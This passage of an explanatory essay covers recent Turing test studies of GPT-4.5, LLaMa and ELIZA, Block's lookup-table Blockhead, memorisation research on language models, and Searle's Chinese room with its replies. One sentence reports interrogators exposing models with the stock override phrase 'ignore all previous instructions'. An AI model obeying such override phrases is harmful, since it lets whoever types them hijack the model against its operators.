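| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

A win rate of 50% could mean that a machine imitates humans perfectly, or that interrogators are guessing. The study included ELIZA to distinguish between these possibilities. The same interrogators correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in 77% of games, so they were not simply guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, which means that interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the actual human.

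Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered study with 15-minute games. It had 205 participants from Prolific, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used the newer GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, slightly more than chance would explain. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Tripling the time did not let people identify the language models, but the study doesn't show whether an expert could do so given several hours.

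### Did the machines meet Turing's prediction?

Turing's figure of 70% correct identification corresponds to a win rate of 30%. Both models easily exceeded that rate with the persona. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 still exceeded it overall, winning 36% of its games. Against the students, it won only 18 of 65 games (28%) with that prompt, but two more wins would have been enough, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

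Turing's prediction was wrong about the date and the size of the machine. He expected this level of play by about 2000, from a computer that could store about a billion bits. GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, and LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which take up thousands of times that much storage.

ELIZA also came close to Turing's figure, missing it by seven percentage points overall and by less than three among the Prolific participants. If a few dozen keyword rules can nearly reach a score, reaching it is weak evidence of thought. Winning half the games is harder to dismiss, because ELIZA never came near 50% with any group in more than 200 games. A program called PC Therapist did fool half its judges in 1991, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the trial was too small to show how it would do against an average interrogator. The language models' results therefore can't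 be explained by people accepting as human any program that replies, but it remains possible that a program could learn to imitate human chat from human writing without understanding it.

### What the interrogators went by

Turing imagined questions about chess, poetry and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation, and many said they could "just tell".

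Questions about the weather or human experiences were popular but helped least, perhaps because the models' training text contains many descriptions of things like love and the feel of wind. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Knowing a lot about language models, or chatting with them often, did not make people reliably better at the game.

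Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it did not know something that "any AI should know". Similarly, several interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human said they didn't think an AI would be so sarcastic or rude. They chose ELIZA because it didn't behave like the polite, helpful chatbots they were used to, not because it seemed very intelligent.

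Jones and Bergen concluded from these findings that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly measure intelligence. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an early version of their study, states this outright, while the published version offers it as one interpretation. They argue that in 1950 a machine would have been recognizable mainly by its lack of intelligence. Now that machines do arithmetic and recall facts better than people, interrogators look for other differences. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the test is "increasingly" measuring humanlikeness.

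The scores support this view. GPT-4o can write a computer program or explain a contract and ELIZA can't, yet GPT-4o scored no higher. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its weights, so its knowledge of the world stayed the same. And the human witnesses lost 73% of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, though nobody doubts that they were thinking. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

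The models may have needed more than slang to win. Jones and Bergen argue that although a superficial fault can make a machine lose, superficial tricks can't make it win, because it has to seem more human than a real person answering the same interrogator. This is plausible, though giving a simple program like ELIZA the same slangy character would have been a fairer check. A witness also has to keep giving relevant replies to unscripted remarks over 15 minutes, which is close to what Descartes asked for.

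The models' use of the persona prompt may be better evidence of understanding than their wins. The prompt described a kind of person, and the models turned that description into suitable replies to questions it did not mention, which is using words correctly in new situations. But they did much worse with only the basic prompt, which told them to seem human but not how. Bergen said that they can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

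### Seeing a mind behind the words

People see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, which psychologists call pareidolia. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a humanlike mind behind text merely because it resembles what people write. Coherent sentences, the word "I", expressions of emotion and apparent responsiveness can trigger it. The older term "ELIZA effect" refers to the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

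The tendency does not depend on language. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described what they saw as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation, which Freire and colleagues take from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that overlooking a mind can be more dangerous than imagining one. Someone who mistakes a rustling bush for a predator loses a few seconds, but failing to recognise a real predator can be fatal. Natural selection would then favour people who see minds too readily.

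Colombatto and Fleming found that many people credit chatbots with some conscious experience, but a survey cannot show whether those people are right. Turing thought it absurd to settle by opinion poll whether machines can think. The bias also does not always favour machines, as the fried-chicken experiment showed.

If people sense a mind behind almost any fluent text, their impression adds little to the weak evidence that fluency itself provides. But the impression isn't evidence against a mind either. Someone who sees faces everywhere is still right when they see one in a portrait. Freire and colleagues accept this point, and say their term does not imply that it is always a mistake to attribute a mental capacity to a machine.

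The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, argue that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might just produce a stronger illusion. That is possible, but an impression that survives hard questioning is still better evidence than one that fades after a few minutes, because fewer simple explanations fit it.

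We know from ELIZA's rules that it did not understand what people told it. A rule that copies whatever follows "I am" into a question gives the same kind of reply to "I am bereaved" and "I am left-handed". Gullibility explains why some people believed ELIZA understood them anyway. To show that people are making the same mistake about a language model, a critic would have to explain what the model does instead of understanding, and then check that it works that way.

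## Could something converse sensibly without thinking?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that replies sensibly to anything an interrogator types, but works in a way he thought nobody could mistake for thinking. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he used the machine to attack behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is just being disposed to behave intelligently, after first making that view as strong as he could.

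### Repairing the behaviourist definition

The crudest version defines intelligence as success in Turing's game, which makes it depend on the judges, who may be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore left the judges out. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could say what makes a reply "sensible" without presupposing intelligence. Under the resulting definition, something is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including ones that nobody makes.

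Philosophers already had standard objections to behaviourism about pain and desire. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you offer only if she believes it is ice cream and not axle grease, so how a desire affects behaviour depends on beliefs. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and others who behave exactly as if they were in pain but feel none. A paralysed person may be in pain and unable to do anything about it.

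Similar cases show that something can be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently, since a clever prisoner might play dumb. Block dealt with these cases by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". The prisoner and the paralysed person both have the capacity to reply sensibly, even if they don't or can't use it. An actor can fake pain without feeling any, but it seemed impossible for something with no intelligence to fake intelligence perfectly, whatever anyone said to it. The repaired definition equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and it survives all the standard objections.

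### A machine that looks up its next line

Block used his machine to make a new objection. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large and clever team with plenty of time and money could, in principle, list every one in which at least one party makes only sensible remarks. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

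The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth line of one of them. Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956.

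Blockhead can reply sensibly for an hour, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. But Block thought that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a child's intelligence is not merely her parents'.

A critic might say that Block had changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Block answered with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game with the other, and so plays brilliantly in both. Anyone who finds out how he does it will stop thinking he is a genius, without having changed what "genius" means.

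Block wrote that Blockhead is unintelligent because all it does is search for an exact match, so it would be just as stupid if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident instead of being copied from intelligent people. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must not come from sentient beings acting out a response to every possible input. Otherwise, someone could say that the conversation does come from thought that took place years earlier.

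### Psychologism and the Martians

Block concluded that behaviourism is false and psychologism is true. Psychologism is the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do, and in everything they would or could do in other circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process their inputs differently.

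Psychologism requires only that some kinds of processing, such as Blockhead's, are not intelligent, so it allows for intelligent minds that work differently from ours. Block imagined that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as if two engineers had solved the same problem in different ways. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent.

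### How large would the table be?

Suppose that people use only 1,000 different words and that every remark is ten words long. There are then 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible remarks, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if only one in 10²⁰ is sensible, the remaining 10¹⁰ remarks can form (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ conversations of 20 remarks each, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

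Block's own rough figure for an hour of conversation was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He noted that the programmers could save much space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. In the example above, the tree would branch only at the interrogator's ten remarks. With 10¹⁰ possibilities for each remark, that still makes (10¹⁰)¹⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ branches, or 10²⁰ for every atom in the observable universe. The tree would also have no reply to gibberish.

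In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses the size of the table to defend Turing's test. He accepts that Blockhead is logically possible but argues that conversation can show that a real machine is not a Blockhead. A machine needs very little storage to get through one particular conversation, and the table becomes enormous only because the machine has to be ready for all the others. Shieber therefore first had to show that a sample of conversations is good evidence about the rest.

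He compared this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 out of 100 darts hit red, red probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it will do so in more than three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is below e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

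Shieber then compared the number of possible conversations with the storage available. He estimated generously that the universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of *n* characters. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more possible conversations than bits to store them in. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the possible conversations would exceed that number after 800 words.

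A larger store also takes longer to search, because no signal travels faster than light. Shieber (2014) took this into account in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* and calculated that no memorising machine could last more than about 27 seconds in a Turing test. One with a radius of a mile, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

This makes passing a long test strong evidence that a machine does something other than look up whole conversations. But the calculation is based on an interrogator who samples fairly from everything a person could say, and real interrogators don't. Many of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, and a modest table of answers to common questions would do much better against them than against someone who asks unusual questions, such as how to get a piano out of a lighthouse. Shieber also claimed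 only to answer Block's objection, and left open whether something else could pass without intelligence.

### Why Block was not worried about the size

Block replied in advance that his machine only has to be possible, because behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is. Suppose someone defines gold as any heavy yellow metal. If there could be a heavy yellow metal that isn't gold, the definition is wrong, even if no such metal exists. For the same reason, it doesn't matter to Block's argument that Blockhead would not fit in the universe. He also speculated that infinitely divisible matter might let its tapes fit inside a human head. Shieber answered that current physics limits the information in any region, however finely matter can be divided, but Block's main argument did not depend on this speculation.

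The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that a behaviourist could amend the definition to exclude machines whose storage or search grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that this amendment gives up behaviourism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber accepted such a condition but argued that an interrogator can check it from outside, given a long enough conversation and some very weak assumptions about physics. According to Shieber (2004), Dowe and Hajek had proposed adding to Turing's test a direct requirement that the program be small relative to what it can do.

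Block and Shieber can both be right. If Blockhead is possible and doesn't think, the capacity to converse does not guarantee thought. But that capacity can still be excellent evidence of thought in a universe where nobody can build Blockhead.

Block also imagined a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude this machine, because it solves the same equations over and over and needs no giant table. Block called it only "arguably" unintelligent, and the case is much less clear than Blockhead's. He also suggested that a machine simulating a person's nervous system might not be intelligent, but told Shieber in 2002 that this suggestion went too far.

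### Are language models Blockheads?

Millière and Buckner argue that language models are not lookup tables, at least not literally. Models memorise some of their training text, but they can store only a limited amount, and they produce text that their training data doesn't contain.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. If a sequence can be written in fewer bits with the help of the trained model, the model must hold the bits saved. The models memorised small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences.

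Other estimates differ, but the differences hardly matter here. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier results at 2 to 4 bits per weight, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 when its models had to memorise random labels. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits. Developers trained one such model on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit, enough to record a single yes-or-no choice, for every 500 tokens.

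LLaMa-3.1-405B, which often passed as human in Jones and Bergen's games, has a capacity of about 1.5 trillion bits by the same figure. By Shieber's reckoning, a pure lookup table of that size could store replies only for conversations of up to about 40 characters, or eight words.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, where there are patterns to learn. A model memorised individual passages until its capacity was nearly full. When the training set grew beyond that, the model began to predict unseen text better, perhaps because it had to save space by using the same information for many passages. The researchers also gave a model the beginnings of passages and checked how often it completed them word for word. With a large enough training set free of duplicates, it did so about as often for passages it had never seen as for those it had trained on, so exact reproduction is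 not always a sign of memorisation.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined what models do reproduce. They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and counted a sequence as memorised if the first 32 tokens led the model to produce exactly the next 32. They sorted these sequences into three groups:

- **Recitation** covers text with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses. It made up most of the total for every model.
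- **Reconstruction** covers text that follows a simple repeating or counting pattern, such as a list of chapter numbers. A model can complete it without having seen that particular list.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, including passages that the model had met only a few times. It rose from 4.49% of the memorised sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

Larger models memorise a greater amount of rare text, as a sceptic might expect. But even the smallest model could continue simple patterns almost as well as the largest.

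### How new is what they write?

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared models' output with the text they were trained on. They used two families of models with public training data, OLMo and Pythia, and gave each model 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry following instructions, and solving a practical problem by using objects in unusual ways. The researchers counted how many runs of four, five and six consecutive words in the output appeared nowhere in the training data. They also had GPT-4o score the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

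The table gives results for OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, and for the human answers supplied with the tasks.

| Task | New six-word runs, model | New six-word runs, people | Quality, model | Quality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of poetry | 87% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Practical problem | 78% | 80% | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Most of the six-word sequences in the model's answers were new, so it wasn't copying whole answers. It did much worse than people at the practical problems, where an answer has to work as well as sound right. The poetry comparison may make the model look better than it is, since some of the human lines could have been in the training data. The four models without instruction training generally did worse than people on a measure that combined novelty and quality.

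New wording is easy to produce. When researchers made OLMo choose less probable words, its output became steadily more original, and eventually much worse. ELIZA would also write a new sentence in reply to "I am jealous of my neighbour's tuba", because its rule would put those words into a question. A new sentence shows that a program did not look up that sentence, but it may still have looked up the pattern the sentence follows.

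### Blends of stored patterns

Block himself suggested a smaller machine that would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Its replies wouldn't have to be perfect, because people also misread questions, get bored and ramble. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out this machine, because the machine wouldn't have to store every possible conversation.

A language model might be a far more elaborate hybrid. Say you ask one for a letter of condolence to a beekeeper whose dog has died. Its training text may not include any such letter, but it includes many letters of condolence and plenty about dogs and bees. The model could follow the usual form and fill it with words that often occur near "dog" and "beekeeper". The letter would be new and might be touching, but the model could produce it this way without understanding what the beekeeper has lost.

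Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that language models interpolate, handling cases similar enough to their training examples, but can't reliably extrapolate to very different ones. The sceptic can point out that models sometimes fail after a small change to a familiar task.

However, the word "pattern" can refer to very different things. One pattern is that letters of condolence begin by saying how sorry the writer is, and another is the rule for adding two numbers. A program that uses the addition rule can add numbers that nobody has added before, and in that respect it is more like the falling-object program EQUATION than LOOK-UP. A fluent letter of condolence doesn't show which kind of pattern the model used.

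Blockhead is easy to judge because it only searches for exact matches. Block said that it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He thought this richness might involve general principles for learning and solving problems, but admitted that he could not say much more about it. His argument gives us a reason to look inside a language model, but he left open what we would have to find there.

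## Could running a program be enough for understanding?

In the *Monadology* of 1714, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, and not to a machine.

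The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* suggests that a visitor to an enlarged brain would see squirts of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, but nothing to explain the experience of understanding a language. So anyone who thinks that brains produce thought has to accept that you can see all the parts of a thinking thing without seeing that it thinks. Similarly, you could walk around an enlarged pocket calculator without noticing that it was adding, unless you knew which voltages stood for which numbers.

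The American philosopher John Searle changed the example by putting somebody inside the machine who could say whether he understood anything.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't say. Programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale could also answer such questions, because they contained a "script", information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some supporters of artificial intelligence concluded that such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories.

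Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined himself locked in a room, where the following happens:

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, so he can follow them.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back.
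4. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers.
5. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English. His answers in the two languages seem equally good to anyone reading them. But Searle knows the English stories are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. He concluded that a computer running the program would understand nothing either, since it would have nothing he lacked.

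Others had already imagined people doing a computer's work. In 1948 Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, passing binary numbers to their neighbours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

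Searle's argument is broader than Block's. Blockhead shows at most that producing conversation by looking up stored replies isn't thinking. Searle argued that no program would be enough for understanding, however it worked, because a person could follow its steps without understanding what they were for.

### What Searle denied

Searle wrote that machines can obviously think, since "we are precisely such machines". He also thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. Whether other materials could produce thought was to him an empirical question, like whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He denied only that anything could understand *solely* because it was running the right program. He called the view that it could "strong AI", a narrower sense of the term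 than when people use it for any claim that machines can be intelligent.

Strong AI, in Searle's sense, is the claim that running the right program guarantees understanding, so a single case of running that program without understanding would refute it. Refuting it would not show that no computer understands, since a computer might understand because of its program together with something else, such as its connections to the world.

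In 1984 Searle restated his reasoning as an argument from premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, or syntax.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. A person's thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, programs are not enough to produce minds.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, objects that the argument confuses programs with the machines that run them. A program is a formal object, like a text, but a computer running it is a physical system in which voltages affect one another, much as neurons do. This physical activity might produce meaning even if the program alone can't. Chalmers made the same point elsewhere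 with a parody of the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

The parody exposes a gap in the argument, but Searle had a reasonable answer. A cake needs particular ingredients, so a cook who follows the recipe with gravel won't get one. The same program, however, can run on silicon chips, on water pipes, or, as Weizenbaum described, on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. These machines share only a pattern in which some states lead to others. Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether having the right pattern is enough for understanding.

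### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system in the room, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he uses for working things out. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. He also thought the reply would make minds far too common. His stomach takes things in, transforms them and produces an output. Somebody could describe this as running a program, but his stomach doesn't understand anything.

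Moving the system into Searle's head doesn't settle the matter, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of a fielder's brain may solve equations that she couldn't solve on paper. So the fact that Searle doesn't understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing inside him does. Supporters of the systems reply also don't have to say that stomachs understand. They can require a particular kind of processing, and a stomach can't answer questions about a story, such as whether a man ate his hamburger.

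Searle was right, however, that good answers alone don't show that the system understands, because he was questioning whether good answers are enough. Neither his example nor the systems reply proves whether the system understands.

### Could there be a second mind in the room?

Some critics, including the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, suggested that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both Searle and the equipment. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. By analogy, a games console can run a clever character and a stupid one without itself being clever or stupid.

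In support of this reply, the philosopher David Cole argues that if somebody asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be about Searle's height or breakfast. They wouldn't express his opinions, and he wouldn't know what they said. The program might also answer questions in Korean as a second character, who has different memories and claims to know no Chinese. If there is any understanding, it seems to belong to these characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows the instructions in his notebooks. He would not be guilty of the destruction, because he wouldn't know it was happening.

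Asking Searle whether he understands Chinese may therefore be like asking one of your neurons whether it understands English. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. They might find it implausible that they understood English together when none of them did alone, but they would be wrong.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that Searle's work could produce a separate understanding that had no effect on his own consciousness. That would be strange, but not impossible. A better objection is that characters can have memories and opinions without having minds. A novelist who doesn't know Chinese can, with a translator's help, write a character who does, but the character has no mind with which to understand it. The virtual mind reply shows that Searle's ignorance is poor evidence about the rest of the system, but we would need other evidence to conclude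 that a second mind exists.

### The robot reply

Some critics agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but think this is because it has never had any contact with the things the words refer to, such as hamburgers. They argue that if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, it could learn about the world as a child does.

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, since the reply adds causal connections to the world. He also denied that these connections would help. He imagined himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols that come from its camera and handing out others that move its legs. He wouldn't know this, and would still only be matching symbols by their shapes.

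The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a man in the robot's head might connect it to the world in the wrong way, but that other kinds of connection might still work. In one family of theories, an internal state is about kiwis if it is connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis. That connection can exist whether or not anyone in the middle knows about it. If these theories are right, Searle's ignorance is no more relevant in the robot than in the room.

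Searle keeps his main conclusion here, because a robot that understands partly through its camera doesn't understand solely through its program. But he hasn't shown that the robot fails to understand. The robot case also leaves open whether a system could get the right connection to hamburgers by learning from text alone.

### The brain simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story and answers the questions. If she understands the story, it is hard to see how the program could fail to understand it.

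Searle imagined replacing the computer with a man operating a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He concluded that the program copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the "causal properties" that give the brain the power to produce thoughts about things.

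This answer depends less on what the man knows than on the intuition that plumbing can't understand, much as Leibniz's mill does. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that such intuitions are unreliable. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains that the magnet's waves oscillate much too slowly for anyone to see. Similarly, we might not recognise understanding when a man carries it out as slowly as one valve at a time.

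Searle compared the brain's power to produce thought with photosynthesis and the production of milk, but he did not identify the properties that give the brain this power. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing your neurons with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. If Searle is right that preserving this pattern of responses isn't enough for understanding, you might go on talking just as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Nothing you said or did would reveal when this happened. This is possible, but to believe it we would need some reason to think that neurons have a relevant property that the chips lack.

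### Functionalism and the nation of China

Searle aimed the Chinese room at strong AI, but it also counts against a more general theory of the mind called functionalism. According to functionalists, a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is, just as anything that holds a door open can be a doorstop. The belief that it is raining, for example, might be a state that usually results from seeing rain and that leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists care about what happens between input and output, so they can agree with Block that Blockhead doesn't think.

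The computational theory of mind is a form of functionalism in which the causal roles that matter are steps in information processing. If it is correct, a computer that processed information in the right way would have the same mental states as a person. Searle accused its supporters of a hidden dualism, because they treat the mind as separable from the brain, just as a program is separable from any particular computer. But they can hold, without believing in a soul, that a mind always needs some physical system, though not necessarily one made of neurons.

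Block attacked functionalism in 1978 by imagining another machine, this one made of people. Every citizen of China gets a list of telephone numbers. At a set time, certain citizens call everyone on their lists. Anyone whose phone rings then calls everyone on their own list, and so on. Nobody has to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters. If that pattern matches the neural activity of someone in pain, it seems functionalists must say that the nation is in pain, even if every citizen feels fine.

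Block was mainly interested in felt experience, and his example is less persuasive about understanding. Suppose the calls copied the brain activity of a lawyer reading a contract, and the nation then gave good advice about a clause nobody had seen before. It would still be odd to say the nation understood the contract, but the advice would need explaining. A person could accept that the nation understood the contract and still deny that it felt anything.

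### Does a wall run a word processor?

Strong AI also assumes that there is a fact about which program a physical object is running. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argued that there isn't. He claimed that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program.

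Hilary Putnam, who had helped develop functionalism, gave a more detailed argument in 1988. He considered a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it keeps changing slightly. We can call all its states during the first minute A, those during the second minute B, those during the third A again, and so on. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. Putnam argued that similar labeling would work for any program of this general type, so if running the right program were enough for a mind, every rock would have one.

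Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that running a program takes more than going through a matching sequence. The object must also be such that it *would* have behaved correctly in circumstances that never arose. He admits that a machine that just alternates between two states is too simple to show the difference, since nearly anything can implement it. The difference appears once a machine responds to inputs, as a turnstile does:

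| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | Unlocked |
| Locked | Push | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | Locked |

We can try to find this two-state machine in a rock by counting a tap on the rock as a coin and a splash of water as a push. Over four minutes the rock gets a tap, a splash, a tap and a splash, while its physical state drifts from *r*₁ through *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄ to *r*₅. If we call the odd-numbered states "locked" and the even-numbered ones "unlocked", everything that happened agrees with the table. But if the first input had been a splash, the machine would have stayed locked, because pushing a locked turnstile doesn't unlock it. If the rock would have drifted into *r*₂ anyway, it would have ended up "unlocked", so it doesn't implement the machine.

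Chalmers found that an object could meet his condition just by keeping a separate record of every input, because someone could label each possible record with the state the machine should be in. He therefore added a requirement for programs with many interacting parts, such as the cells of a computer's memory. Each part of the program must correspond to a separate part of the object, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. An object could still meet this requirement trivially if every part recorded the state of all the others, but even with three parts it would have to triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

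Searle granted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall. He thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a 0 or a 1 unless somebody treats it as one, so computation always depends on an observer. But only the label depends on us. A coin will release a turnstile's bar whether we call its states "locked" and "unlocked" or "A" and "B". *Searle's Wall* (2013) goes further, arguing that Searle's account implies that nothing computes, not even an ordinary personal computer.

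In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which any open physical system, over a limited time, goes through the sequence of states in some particular run of a program. This would be a problem if the sequence were enough for a mind. But understanding includes being able to deal with new cases, so how a system would have answered a different question is clearly relevant to whether it understands, though it is perhaps hard to see why unused possibilities should affect what someone feels at a given moment.

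### Storms and sums

Searle also argued that simulating something is different from producing it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Chalmers answers that it depends on what you are simulating. A storm has to include wind and water, and digestion has to break down food, so a program that simulates them doesn't produce them. Other things, including calculation, depend only on how the parts of a system affect one another, so they survive when you replace the parts with different ones that do the same jobs. A program that simulates a careful clerk adding 34957 and 70764 produces the correct sum, 105721, so it has done the calculation too.

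Searle would have said the computer doesn't know that the numerals stand for numbers. The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly held that adding machines don't literally add, and that people add by using them. They have a point about meaning, but the machine does carry out the steps that reliably turn two numerals into the numeral for their sum. Those steps are part of what a person does when adding, and the simulation reproduces them.

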